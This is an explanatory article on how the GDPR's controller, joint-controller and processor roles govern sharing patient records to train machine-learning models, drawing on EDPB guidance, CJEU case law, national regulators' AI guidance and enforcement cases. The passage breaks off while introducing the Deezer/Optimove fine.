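# How the GDPR's controller and processor roles constrain data sharing for machine learning training

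## The GDPR's roles and what training a model does with personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's general law on the use of information about people. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (European Union, 2016), is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state, so national parliaments don't have to turn it into national law first. It covers hospitals, shops, ministries and software firms, but not police work or purely private or household activity. A company with an establishment in the EU is still covered if its servers are elsewhere, because the law applies to the establishment's activities wherever the computing happens.

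*The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) describes the GDPR as an extension and refinement of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which few companies obeyed because the fines were so small. The directive already distinguished controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, who work on a controller's behalf. The GDPR kept that distinction and attached much heavier consequences to it. When someone wants to train a machine-learning model on other people's records, the distinction determines who may use the records and who is responsible if the use is unlawful.

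In an invented example, hospitals A, B and C hold 12,000, 5,000 and 3,000 patient records. They want to work with a software company that already hosts hospital A's records to train a model that predicts readmission, meaning a patient's return to hospital soon after discharge. Working together would give them more cases to learn from. If one record in ten ends in a readmission, the three hospitals have 2,000 cases between them, compared with 300 at hospital C alone.

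### The terms

Article 4 of the GDPR defines the roles, except for the rule on joint controllers, which is in Article 26. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, publishes Article 4 in *CHAPTER I*.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person | A discharge letter |
| Data subject | The person the data are about | The patient |
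| Processing | Any operation on personal data, automated or not | Storing, reading, combining or deleting a record |
| Controller | Whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data | A hospital that keeps records in order to treat its patients |
| Joint controllers | Two or more controllers that together decide the purposes and means of the same processing | An airline, a hotel chain and a travel agency that set up one booking platform |
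| Processor | A separate body that processes personal data on a controller's behalf | A call centre that uses a client's customer database to answer that client's customers |
| Recipient | Anyone who receives personal data from someone else | The hotel that gets a guest's name from a travel agency |
| Third party | Anyone other than the data subject, the controller, the processor and the people who work under their direct authority | A parent company that asks its subsidiary for staff records |

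The GDPR defines personal data broadly. A person counts as identifiable if someone can single them out indirectly, for instance through an identification number, location data or a genetic trait, so deleting the names from a patient file does not take it outside the law. Article 4 calls data pseudonymised if nobody can tie them to a person without additional information that is kept separately. It is harder to determine whether such data are still personal data in the hands of someone who lacks that information, and there is case law on this question. Stricter rules apply to "data concerning health", which covers any personal data that reveal something about a person's state of health, including the fact that the person received care.

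The terms "recipient" and "third party" describe a position in relation to somebody else and carry no duties of their own. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body through which the EU's data protection authorities issue common guidance, explains them in its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). A processor is a recipient but not a third party. A third party that receives records and uses them for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use, with all a controller's duties. Employees are neither processors nor third parties so long as they stay within what their employer authorises, because the law treats them as part of the employer. One ward of hospital A therefore cannot be another ward's processor. Two companies in the same group are separate bodies, though, so a transfer between them is not internal despite their common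 ownership.

### What the patient can demand, and from whom

Articles 12 to 22 of the GDPR, in Chapter III, set out data subjects' rights. Four of these rights are directly relevant to training, and a patient exercises all four against the controller.

The right to information applies first. A controller must tell people who it is, why it uses their data, on what legal basis and who will receive them. If it later wants to use the data for another purpose, it must tell them before it starts. The exceptions depend on where the data came from. A body that obtained the records from somebody else may skip individual notices when they would take disproportionate effort, an exception written particularly with research and statistics in mind. It must then protect people in other ways, such as by making the information public. A body that collected the data from the patients themselves has no such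 exception in the GDPR and may leave out only what they already know, unless national law has narrowed the duty. On the face of the text, hospital A must therefore inform its patients before it trains a model on the data it collected from them, while a partner that only receives copies may not have to notify them individually.

The right of access entitles patients to learn whether a controller is processing their data and to get a copy. The right to erasure applies on listed grounds, such as when the controller no longer needs the data, the patient has withdrawn the consent the processing relied on, or the processing was unlawful. It does not apply where deletion would probably make scientific research impossible or seriously impair it. A controller that erases a record must also notify everyone it disclosed the record to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Deletion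 therefore also has to cover the copies made for training.

The right to object is narrower, applying when the processing is based on a public task or someone's legitimate interests. If someone objects, the controller must stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. Patients may also object to research use, unless the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest.

A controller normally has one month to respond to a person's request about their data and may not charge for it. It can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous. A patient of hospital A who wants to know what has happened to her record writes to the hospital. The hospital's contract with the software company that hosts the record must require the company to help it answer. Joint controllers must divide this work among themselves, but the patient may contact any of them regardless of what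 they agreed.

### What training does

A model of this kind is a formula that turns facts about a patient into a prediction. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in the formula. For example, one weight might set how much each earlier admission adds to the predicted risk. A training program compares the model's predictions with what happened, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Anyone who has the formula and the trained weights can run the model without seeing the records used to train it.

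People speak of "training" as though it were one act. Legally it is a chain of them. Article 4(2) contains a long list of operations that count as processing, from collection and storage to "alignment or combination" and destruction, and it makes no difference that a machine does the work and no human reads a single record. In the hospital example the chain would run like this:

1. Collecting: each hospital picks out the relevant records from the system it uses for patient care.
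2. Copying: it extracts them into another system, and perhaps sends them to another party, which makes the copy a disclosure as well.
3. Labelling: somebody marks each record with the answer the model should learn, here whether the patient came back.
4. Merging: somebody brings the 20,000 records into one format and one file, and has to work out which patients appear at two hospitals.
5. Training: the program uses the file to set the weights.
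6. Evaluating: the developers test the model on records they held back from training.
7. Releasing the weights: whoever holds the model hands it to others or publishes it.

In the seventh step, unlike the other six, the parties pass on model weights rather than records. This step is processing of personal data only if personal data remain in the weights. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), that can happen, and authorities have to assess it for each model.

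In the same opinion, the EDPB divides a model's life into a development phase, which covers everything up to and including training, and a deployment phase, which covers its later use. This division is convenient, but in its guidelines the EDPB assesses roles for specific sets of data or operations, so one organisation can be a controller for collecting data and a processor for merging it. Its role depends on what it actually decides, and the label in a contract does not settle it.

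### What depends on the role

A controller needs a legal basis, one of the grounds on which the GDPR permits processing, and for health data it also needs an exception from a general ban. It is responsible for complying with all the data protection principles and must be able to prove that it does. A processor needs no legal basis of its own because, in the EDPB's reading, the lawfulness of its processing derives from the controller's. This is the role's main advantage for a software company, but the company may process the data only as the controller has instructed.

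The rest of the division can be read off the checklists in the EDPB's *Data controller or data processor*, a page for non-lawyers.

| | Controller | Processor |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' requests | Answers them | Helps the controller answer them |
| Security | Must ensure it | Must ensure it |
| Data breach | Notifies the authority and, where applicable, the patients | Notifies the controller |
| Records of processing | Keeps them | Keeps them |
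| Bringing in others | Chooses a suitable processor and signs a binding contract | Needs the controller's authorisation for a sub-processor |

Before the GDPR, processors had almost no direct legal duties. A processor can now face fines and claims for damages in its own right.

Controllers also have broader liability for damages than processors. Under Article 82, reprinted in *CHAPTER VIII* by Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), every controller involved in unlawful processing is liable for the harm it causes. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. Either can avoid liability by proving that it was in no way responsible. Where several are responsible, the injured person can recover the whole sum from any one of them, and the one who paid then has to collect the others' shares.

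Article 83 sets two levels of fine. For an undertaking, the maximum at each level is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of its worldwide turnover in the previous year.

| Level | Ceiling | What falls under it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 83(4) | €10 million or 2% | Mostly organisational duties: contracts with processors, arrangements between joint controllers, security, records, breach notices, impact assessments |
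| Article 83(5) | €20 million or 4% | The basic principles, legal basis and consent, the rules on health data, data subjects' rights, transfers outside the EU |

At both levels the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €2 billion faces maximum fines of €40 million and €80 million. If hospital A let the software company work on its records without a written contract, both would be exposed to fines at the lower level. Training on the records without a legal basis falls under the higher level. Both infringements can occur together. The EDPB warns in its guidelines that if the relationship between controller and processor is unclear, there may be no legal basis for passing data between them.

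These are the maximum fines. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in two cases, announced in *Only a wrongful infringement of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2023), that an authority can fine only intentional or negligent infringements and must base the maximum on the turnover of the company's whole group. Member states may also decide whether, and how far, fines apply to public bodies, so a public hospital may face a lower fine than its commercial partner, or none. Authorities can also restrict or ban the processing, which may harm a training project more than a fine would.

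### Who interprets the law

National supervisory authorities apply the GDPR day to day. They investigate, order changes and impose fines, and those affected can challenge their binding decisions in the national courts. The EDPB sits above them, and its documents differ widely in legal weight.

The EDPB's binding decisions settle disputes between authorities. For example, the Irish authority drafted a decision against WhatsApp over transparency, other authorities objected, and the EDPB required changes, including to the amount of the fines, which finally totalled €225 million. Such a decision binds the authorities concerned unconditionally, and the company can challenge it in the EU's own courts, as the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2026 in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P*. The court sent the question of whether WhatsApp had broken the law back to the General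 Court, the EU's lower court.

EDPB guidelines and opinions are not binding. When Meta tried to annul an EDPB opinion on "consent or pay" models, in which users either accept targeted advertising or pay a fee, the General Court of the European Union refused to examine the opinion's merits. It held that the opinion was not meant to produce binding legal effects (*Ordonnance du Tribunal (dixième chambre)*, 2025). Meta appealed in July 2025 (LexisNexis, *Meta appeals to CJEU against General Court order*, 2025). Opinion 28/2024 on AI models is the same type of opinion, adopted under the same provision.

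An EDPB opinion is still more than advice. Authorities must take "utmost account" of it, and the EDPB accepted in the Meta case that a later binding decision could make an opinion's content compulsory for an authority. A company that departs from an opinion should expect to have to defend itself.

Draft guidance carries less weight than final guidance because the EDPB usually publishes guidelines for public consultation before it adopts them, and the wording can change in between. The guidelines on controllers and processors, for example, appeared as a draft in September 2020 and in final form in July 2021. Although a draft is good evidence of what the authorities currently think, it is a poor basis for a contract meant to last ten years.

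The Court of Justice has the final say on what the GDPR means. National courts send it questions, as a Lithuanian and a German court did in the cases on fines, and its answers bind them. The EDPB's guidelines on roles rely heavily on the Court's earlier judgments, but if a later judgment contradicts a guideline, the judgment prevails.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would have added a paragraph to the GDPR's definition of personal data with pseudonymised data in mind. The IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, reported from a leaked copy that a compromise draft circulated among the member states in February 2026 dropped the addition. In May the EU institutions reached a provisional deal on the part concerning the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI systems. The GDPR part was still contested then, according to the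 law firm Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

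## How a party's role is determined

The roles of Hospital A and the software company depend on who decides why and how to process the data. The EDPB treats this as a question of fact that the parties cannot negotiate. Otherwise they could choose which of them was responsible. Its guidelines on controllers and processors give a method for determining the roles, which Sweden's data protection authority has since applied to companies that supply AI.

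### The test

The parties begin by listing what will happen to the data, because roles can differ from one operation to the next. The EDPB illustrates this with an employer's salary records. The employer hires a payroll company and tells it whom to pay, how much and by what date, and how long to keep the data. The payroll company is a processor, even though it picks its own software. It then sends the payment details to a bank, which decides what data it needs and how long to store them, so the bank is a controller. An accounting firm that audits the employer's books is normally a controller too, because it decides what to examine. It would be a processor if the law imposed no specific duties on it and the employer gave it very detailed instructions.

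The parties can also divide the work too finely when they assess their roles. Copying, labelling and merging records may each look like a separate technical task with its own aim. The EDPB therefore asks the parties to then check whether the whole chain of operations forms one set that serves a single purpose. In a training project it usually does, since they label discharge records in order to train a model.

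For each operation or set of operations, the parties then ask why the processing takes place and who decided that it should. Sometimes a law names the controller, which is decisive if that body can actually exercise control. More often, a law gives a body a task that requires personal data, as when municipalities must pay welfare benefits, and that body is then the controller for that data. By the same reasoning, a hospital that must by law keep patient files is the controller of those files. But the duty to keep files doesn't cover training models on them, so the training needs its own analysis.

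A processor can never decide the purpose of the processing. It can still have a commercial interest in the work, because the EDPB does not count payment for services as a purpose. A company that gains nothing else from the processing acts for its client.

The controller must also decide some of the means of processing. The EDPB reserves the "essential means" for the controller: which data to process, which people's data to include, how long to process it and who may have access. These decisions largely determine whether the processing is lawful, necessary and proportionate. A processor may decide more practical matters, such as the type of hardware or software and the detailed security measures. The controller remains responsible for security, so it must know what the processor has chosen.

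This scheme fits standard products less well, because the supplier designs everything before the customer arrives. The EDPB discusses a cloud storage provider that offers its contract on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. The customer is still the controller, since it decided to use the service for its own purposes, and the provider is a processor as long as it only stores the data. The provider must describe the service in detail, and the customer must actively approve it and ask for changes where necessary. The provider cannot later change an essential element without the customer's approval, and posting new terms on its website does not count as requesting approval. A small customer's lack of bargaining power does not justify accepting unlawful terms.

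A contract is useful evidence of a party's role. The EDPB accepts the controller named in a contract if there is no reason to doubt it, but the facts prevail if they contradict the contract. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, took the same position in general guidance of June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Commission on Informatics and Liberty adopted guidance*. Owning the software or the database rights does not settle a party's role, because the GDPR's roles are independent of intellectual property law. The type of organisation does not settle it either. If a university designs a clinical trial alone and a hospital merely accepts the protocol, the hospital is the university's processor for the trial but remains the controller for the same patients' care records.

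Access to the data does not decide a party's role. The EDPB compares two companies that want to know which consumers might like their products. The first gives a research agency a list of questions to ask people and receives only statistics. It is a controller, even though it never sees the individual answers, because the agency collected them for it and on its instructions. The second buys statistics from an agency that had already gathered its data by its own methods. The second company has no role, and the agency is the sole controller. An IT specialist who glimpses a few records while fixing a bug has had access to the data but is neither controller nor processor.

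### A controller that never touched the data

Case C-683/21, one of the two December 2023 cases on fines, also tested how far this goes. In March 2020, Lithuania's health minister told the National Public Health Centre to obtain an IT system at once for registering and monitoring people exposed to COVID-19. Three days later, a person claiming to represent the centre emailed a company, ITSS, to say that the centre had selected it to create an app. More emails followed, copied to the centre's director, and other employees of the centre wrote to the company about the questions the app should ask. The app appeared in Google's store on 4 April and in Apple's two days later, with a privacy policy that named both the centre and the company as controllers. By 26 May, 3,802 people had used it and entered details such as their identity numbers, addresses and coordinates.

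In May the centre asked ITSS to remove every reference to the centre, and in June it cancelled its planned purchase of the app for lack of money. The Lithuanian data protection authority treated ITSS as a joint controller, fining it €3,000 and the centre €12,000. In court, the centre argued that ITSS was the sole controller, while ITSS argued that it was only the centre's processor.

In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 5 December 2023*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a body in the centre's position can be a controller if it actually influenced the purposes and means of the processing for its own ends. The CJEU found strong signs of such influence in the file. The centre had commissioned the app to help it manage the pandemic, had foreseen that the app would process users' personal data, and had taken an active part in choosing the questions and their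 wording. It could be a controller even though it had not processed any data itself, signed a contract, acquired the app or authorised its release. The privacy policy named the centre, but this would matter only if the centre had expressly or implicitly agreed to be named.

Under the judgment's one exception, a body that expressly objects before an app's release is not the controller of the resulting processing. The CJEU left the Lithuanian court to establish whether the centre had done so. The request of 15 May would hardly qualify, since it came almost six weeks after the app went live and, as the judgment describes it, concerned only the use of the centre's name.

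Two other parts of the ruling are relevant to training. Using personal data to test an IT system is processing, whatever the reason for the test, unless the data are anonymous or fictitious. Evaluating a model on real patient records therefore counts as processing. An authority can also fine a controller for what its processor does on its behalf, but not where the processor pursued its own purposes.

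*When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools* (Guild, 2024) describes the judgment as the Grand Chamber's first on legal responsibility for the use of personal data by AI tools, but notes that the term "artificial intelligence" never appears in it. The facts only modestly support that description, since the app put questions to people and stored the answers. The judgment is still a good guide to training by analogy. The centre's role rested on commissioning a tool, setting its objective and shaping the data it collected, and a hospital that orders a prediction model does the same.

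### Fine-tuning by a supplier

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, published AI-specific guidance in June 2026, titled *Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer* ("Roles under the GDPR in the fine-tuning of AI applications"). It followed a three-month pilot in which IMY's specialists advised Eggsplain, a Swedish company that supplies servers, data-centre capacity and an app store for AI applications. Eggsplain does not build models from scratch, but some of its applications contain fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on a narrower data set to do a particular job better.

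In one of the four scenarios IMY worked through, a supplier passes on somebody else's application without fine-tuning it and has no access to the customer's data. The supplier then normally has no GDPR role in what the customer does with the application, but it is still a controller for its own records of user accounts, licences and bills.

A supplier that fine-tunes a model on its own initiative, to sell to a wider group of customers, is normally a controller for any personal data in the fine-tuning set. It has decided that the model needs fine-tuning, which material to use and how to adapt the model, and the result becomes part of its own product.

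If the supplier fine-tunes the model for one customer on that customer's instructions, the customer is normally the controller and the supplier its processor. According to IMY, the customer states the purpose, selects or supplies the training data, says what the supplier should optimise or validate the model against, and sets the limits for training and testing. The supplier contributes expertise and may choose the tools, working method and certain technical settings.

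A supplier and customer may also develop an application together. If both influence the purpose and the essential means of the processing, they are probably joint controllers. A shared commercial interest alone is not enough. They may also become joint controllers later, if the supplier first fine-tunes a model for the customer and the two then agree to develop it further. IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, would assess the later work separately, so the parties can remain controller and processor for the original fine-tuning.

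The customer's use of the finished application also needs to be assessed separately. The customer is normally the controller for that use, and the supplier is a processor if it runs the environment that holds the customer's data. A supplier that only sells, leases or installs a server is neither a controller nor a processor, but it can become a processor if it moves the customer's databases or user accounts onto that server. A supplier that analyses old support tickets to improve its own customer service is normally a controller for that analysis, even though customers sent in the tickets to get help.

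IMY mostly writes that the facts point towards a role, and it warns that new legislation, case law or EDPB guidance could change its view. The report advises a company rather than deciding a dispute, and it covers one supplier with one customer. It is useful for its list of what a customer decides when the supplier is a genuine processor.

### Which training decisions are essential means

The EDPB's examples of essential means come from ordinary administration and leave out many of the decisions that engineers make. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft on private organisations that collect web data for training, calls for a case-by-case analysis of who is controller, joint controller or processor.

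The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR with the same roles. *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?*, a guidance page from the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives a more detailed list of decisions that may make an organisation a controller. They include the source and nature of the training data, what the model predicts, the broad kind of algorithm, the features (the facts about each person that the model uses), key parameters and the measures of success. A processor may be able to take other decisions, such as the choice of programming language, code libraries, storage format and ways to save computing power. The ICO offers both lists as questions for later guidance, and they do not bind EU authorities.

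The CNIL is firmer about the choice of data set, which it treats as an essential means. In its example, a video streaming platform trains a recommendation system on customer data it originally collected to provide its service. The platform is the controller for the training because it chose both the purpose and the data set.

Applied to the readmission project, the EDPB's criterion gives the results below. "Inference" marks a placing that the guidance does not settle.

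| Decision | Example | Placing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data set | Hospital A's discharge records | Essential | CNIL |
| Categories of data | Age, diagnoses, earlier admissions | Essential | EDPB |
| Data subjects | Adults discharged in the last five years | Essential | EDPB |
| Retention | When to delete the training copy | Essential | EDPB |
| Target variable | Return to hospital within 30 days | Part of the purpose | Inference |
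| Measure of success | How many false alarms to accept for each readmission caught | Essential | Inference |
| Architecture | Decision tree or neural network | Essential if it changes the data needed, otherwise not | Inference |
| Learning rate | How far each training step moves the weights | Non-essential | Inference |
| Code library | Which software package runs the training | Non-essential | EDPB |
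| Hardware | Which processors run the training | Non-essential | EDPB |

The target variable belongs with the purpose because it determines what the project is for. The same discharge records could train a model to predict readmissions or unpaid bills, and patients would see those as very different uses. The case for including the measure of success is weaker because it doesn't change the data. But it determines which patients the hospital will wrongly flag or miss, and IMY also leaves it to the customer to specify what the supplier should validate the model against.

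The choice of model architecture is the hardest to classify. A neural network is software, and the EDPB lets a processor choose software. Yet the ICO lists choosing the broad kind of algorithm among the decisions that may make a party a controller. In *AI system development* (2026), the CNIL, the French authority, tells developers to prefer the technique that reaches the desired result with the least personal data, and not to use deep learning routinely. If a neural network needs all 12,000 of hospital A's records and a decision tree would perform as well with 4,000, the hospital ought to choose between them, because the choice determines how many patients' data the project uses. If both would use the same file for the same time, the choice looks like a practical matter that a processor could decide.

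The learning rate is easier to treat as a processor's choice. However, the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation on who is responsible along the AI supply chain, discusses such settings among decisions about the nature of the processing, because they influence how the model performs. If that influence were enough to make a choice a controller's decision, almost every engineer who tunes a model would be making controller decisions. The learning rate does not change which data the program reads, whose data they are, how long anyone keeps them or who sees them, and IMY allows a processor to choose certain technical settings.

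The English version of the CNIL's guidance on controllers lists hardware, software and security among the essential means, whereas the EDPB gives them as examples of what a processor may decide. The EDPB's version is safer to follow because it is the common position of the EU's data protection authorities.

### When the customer only sets a goal

Most of the CNIL's examples for AI developers follow easily from the test. A developer that starts a project for its own purposes and selects the training data is a controller. If it hires a contractor with precise instructions for building the data set, the contractor is its processor. A developer that fine-tunes a ready-made model for its own purpose, on a data set it has put together, is a controller for the fine-tuning. A company that trains a chatbot on public web pages is also a controller. A public body that publishes property data for free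 reuse is, in principle, responsible for the publication, and a company that trains a price model on the data is responsible for that use.

The roles are more contentious when a customer commissions a system from a developer. The CNIL treats the customer as the controller if it determines the purpose and the means, including the techniques. If the customer only sets a goal and the developer designs the system, the CNIL treats the developer as the controller. This broadly matches the EDPB's rule that a controller must determine more than the purpose. The CNIL's reference to techniques seems to demand more, because the EDPB lets a client leave technical choices to its processor. Few hospitals employ people who could choose a training technique, but under the EDPB's approach a hospital without them can still be the controller if it decides which patients and data the project uses, for how long,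 and who has access.

The CNIL and the ICO also differ on the role of a customer that has little influence over the main decisions. In the CNIL's example, the developer is a controller, but the CNIL does not specify whether the customer is one too. The ICO tends to treat both as controllers. In its example, a company sends its customer data to a developer for fine-tuning. If the company has meaningful influence over the main decisions, the developer is its processor. If not, the ICO would treat them as joint controllers because their purposes and means are inextricably linked. The ICO believes that many firms describe themselves as controller and processor when "joint controllers" would be more accurate.

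C-683/21 does not resolve whether setting a goal is enough to make a body a controller, because the health centre also helped to write the app's questions, which determined what data the app collected. A body that had only sent one email asking for "an app against COVID" would have been a harder case.

### Developers, providers and deployers

People who work with AI usually distinguish developers, who build a model, from deployers, who use it, but the ICO points out that these terms do not always correspond to controllers and processors. A developer is a controller when it trains a model for itself. When it runs the model for a client, it may be a processor or a joint controller, and if it has only sold a product, it may have no role in the client's processing. A deployer can have trouble acting as a controller in any real sense if the developer will not say what data went into the model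 or how it works. The ICO advises such a deployer to ask for the information it needs, or else to recognise that the developer controls part of the processing. The ICO wrote this for a consultation and has since moved on to other work. Jameson reports in *Mind the gap* that in October 2026 the Information Commission, as the regulator is now known, published expectations for developers of generative models.

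The EU's AI Act uses the roles of provider and deployer rather than controller and processor. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. The CNIL's *Introduction to the self-assessment guide for AI systems* says that providers and users (an earlier term for deployers) can each be controllers, processors or both when the system processes personal data. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, attributes the mismatch between the two sets of roles to the nature of the two laws. The AI Act regulates product safety, while the GDPR protects a fundamental right, so the AI Act attaches duties to bringing a product into use and the GDPR attaches them to decisions about people's data.

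A party's role under the AI Act does not determine its role under the GDPR. If hospital A has the software company build a readmission tool and then runs it under the hospital's own name, the hospital is the tool's provider under the AI Act, although it wrote none of the code. The company may be only a processor under the GDPR. If the company instead sells the tool under its own brand, the company is the provider, but its GDPR role in the training still depends on who decided why and how the records were used. A contract that labels the parties "provider" and "deployer" therefore does not settle their GDPR duties.

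The European Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, have confirmed this. The IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported in June that a first draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year.

### Hospital A and the software company

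The company hosts hospital A's records for the hospital's purposes, so it is a processor for the hosting. Encrypting the files would not change that. In the EDPB's example, a hosting firm that holds encrypted data is a processor even though it does not determine whether the data are personal.

Training is a new set of processing operations, and the parties' roles in it depend on who makes the decisions. Suppose a hospital hires a company to train a model for its own wards that predicts which patients will return within 30 days. The hospital selects adults discharged in the last five years, approves a list of fields, limits access to four named engineers and orders the company to delete the training copy after six months. The company chooses the code library, the hardware and the learning rate. The hospital is then the controller for every step from extraction to evaluation, and the company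 is its processor. This holds even if the hospital never opens the training file and receives only the finished model, and even if the company drafted the contract.

If the company instead proposes the project because it wants a product to sell to other hospitals, decides that it needs ten years of records on every patient, and keeps the file for future versions, it has chosen the purpose and the essential means. It is therefore a controller for that training, regardless of its label in the hosting contract. A processor that does this with a customer's data without permission also breaks the GDPR by exceeding its instructions. Adding hospitals B and C would change the analysis again, because several organisations might then take the decisions together.

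Many real projects would fall between these two cases. Suppose a hospital manager asks for "something that cuts readmissions", and the company returns with a complete design. On the CNIL's approach, the company is a controller if the hospital makes no further decisions. The hospital can take the role back before training starts by following the same steps the EDPB expects of someone who buys a standard cloud service. The company describes which patients, fields, storage periods and recipients its design involves, and the hospital decides whether to accept them or ask for changes. Someone at the hospital has to understand the description well enough to refuse part of it, since the test is who actually decided. The correspondence is worth keeping because messages about which fields to drop would help show who made the decisions, much as the health centre's part in drafting the app's questions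 did in Lithuania.

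## Why a processor may not train its own model on a customer's data

The software company may train a readmission model for hospital A as its processor, but it may not use the same records to train a model for itself. This follows from Article 28 of the GDPR, which requires a controller's contract with its processor to state that the processor will handle personal data only on the controller's instructions. Article 29 extends the duty to follow those instructions to people who work for either party.

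### Instructions

A processor may handle personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, and Article 28(3)(a) requires their contract to say so. In its guidelines on controllers and processors, the EDPB expects the controller to give instructions for each processing activity. These can be given by email if the parties can keep a record of them. The processor may also propose an instruction. For example, if a company's engineers suggest adding earlier diagnoses to a hospital's training file and the hospital agrees, the suggestion becomes part of the hospital's instructions.

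The contract must also specify the operations, their purpose and duration, the types of data and the groups of people concerned. The EDPB does not accept a contract that describes the data only as "personal data" as defined in the GDPR. For health data, the parties must at least name the type, such as health records. A hosting contract for hospital A would therefore list operations such as storage, backup and retrieval, for the purpose of patient care. Training is not one of these operations, so the company needs a new instruction even if the model is for the hospital.

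The company may go beyond the hospital's instructions only where EU or national law requires it to, and it must normally tell the hospital first. Such a law might require a company to hand over certain records, but it is very unlikely to require one to train a commercial product.

A processor must also tell the controller immediately if it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law. The EDPB suggests a contract clause that lets the processor suspend the work until the controller confirms, changes or withdraws the instruction. In its recommendations on AI development, the CNIL tells developers who act as processors to assess compliance at their own level, to alert the customer to problems, and not to use the data for anything else.

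A customer's carelessness also does not excuse a processor's own failures. According to Mondaq's *French data protection authority fined medical software provider for GDPR violations*, the CNIL fined a supplier of software for medical laboratories after the identities and health data of nearly 500,000 people appeared on the internet. The CNIL classed the supplier as a processor and faulted it for, among other things, having no compliant contracts with the laboratories.

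### Subcontractors and the end of the contract

Training often needs more computing power than a hosting company owns. If the company rents it from a cloud provider and copies the training file there, the provider becomes a sub-processor, and Article 28(2) requires the company to get the hospital's written authorisation first. To decide whether to authorise this, the hospital needs a list of the intended sub-processors, with their locations, their tasks and proof of their safeguards.

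The authorisation can be specific or general. With a specific authorisation, the hospital approves one named sub-processor for one activity, and the EDPB treats silence as a refusal. With a general authorisation, the company may add or replace sub-processors if it points out each change to the hospital in time for the hospital to object, and it may treat silence as agreement. Giving the hospital an online list to check is not enough.

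If the company sends the hospital's records to an outside developer that offers fine-tuning as a service, the developer is a sub-processor. Under Article 28(4), the company must bind the developer to the same obligations, in substance if not in wording, and remains fully liable to the hospital if the developer fails to meet them. Like the company, the developer may not keep the records for its own next model. If the developer or its computers are outside the EU, the hospital's instructions must also allow the transfer. The same applies if the company wants to use one of its own divisions outside the EU.

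When the service ends, Article 28(3)(g) requires the company to delete or return the data, as the hospital chooses, and the hospital can change its choice until then. The company must delete all existing copies unless EU or national law requires it to keep them, and the EDPB expects it to confirm the deletion within an agreed time. A training project produces many copies, such as the extracted file, the cleaned and labelled versions, and the part held back for evaluation. The company cannot keep any of them to develop later versions of its software.

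### One host, forty customers

Suppose the software company hosts records for forty hospitals, including hospital A, with an average of 6,000 records each. That makes 240,000 records, twenty times as many as hospital A has. A model trained on all of them would probably be better than one trained on hospital A's alone, and the company has the technical means to build the training file without asking anyone.

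A processor may lawfully keep different controllers' records side by side. The EDPB describes a group of companies that share one customer database on the parent company's servers. Each company enters its own customers' data, decides who has access to it and when to delete it, and cannot use the others' data. Each is therefore a separate controller despite the shared database and servers, and the parent is their processor for storage.

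Merging the records for training is different because no single hospital can decide to do it. Hospital A can give instructions about its own 12,000 records but not about anyone else's. If the company makes the decision instead, it has set a purpose of its own, and Article 28(10) treats it as the controller of that processing. The EDPB gives the example of an advertising firm whose contract calls it a processor. The firm runs campaigns for a client but also uses the client's customer database to develop its own business. Article 28(10) makes the firm a controller for that second use, with a controller's duties and liability, but the use still breaks the GDPR.

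The CNIL applies similar reasoning to AI suppliers in its how-to sheets. If a supplier uses the same data set for several customers of separate services, that is generally a decisive sign that it is a controller, at least for building the data set. A supplier that assembled a data set on its own initiative and uses it to develop systems for each customer is probably the controller of that data set. It may still be a processor in the individual projects, for example when it works on data the customer provided.

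The company could try to avoid a merged file by training a single model on the forty hospitals' records, one hospital at a time. By the CNIL's logic this should not help, because each hospital's records would still serve the other thirty-nine, and the company alone would have decided this. The company may, however, train forty separate models, each on one hospital's records and under that hospital's instructions. It may also reuse its code and its engineers' experience across projects, provided that it does not carry over any patient data.

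About 25,000 medical practices and 500 health centres used software from the French company Cegedim Santé, according to a decision by the CNIL (2024). The company invited a panel of doctors, selected by location, age and specialty, to join an "observatory". It then extracted data from the participating doctors' patient files, and its clients used the data for health studies and statistics. These studies have a different purpose from the doctors' treatment of their patients, so the company's role as host could not by itself justify them.

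### The Deezer data

In December 2025 the CNIL fined Mobius Solutions, a processor that had used a customer's data for its own benefit. The Israeli marketing company, which trades as Optimove, had run personalised advertising campaigns for the music streaming service Deezer. In November 2022 Deezer reported that its users' data were on the dark web and that its former processor was involved. The breach affected 46.9 million users, 9.8 million of them in France, according to PPC Land's *Deezer's marketing partner hit with €1 million in processor violations*.

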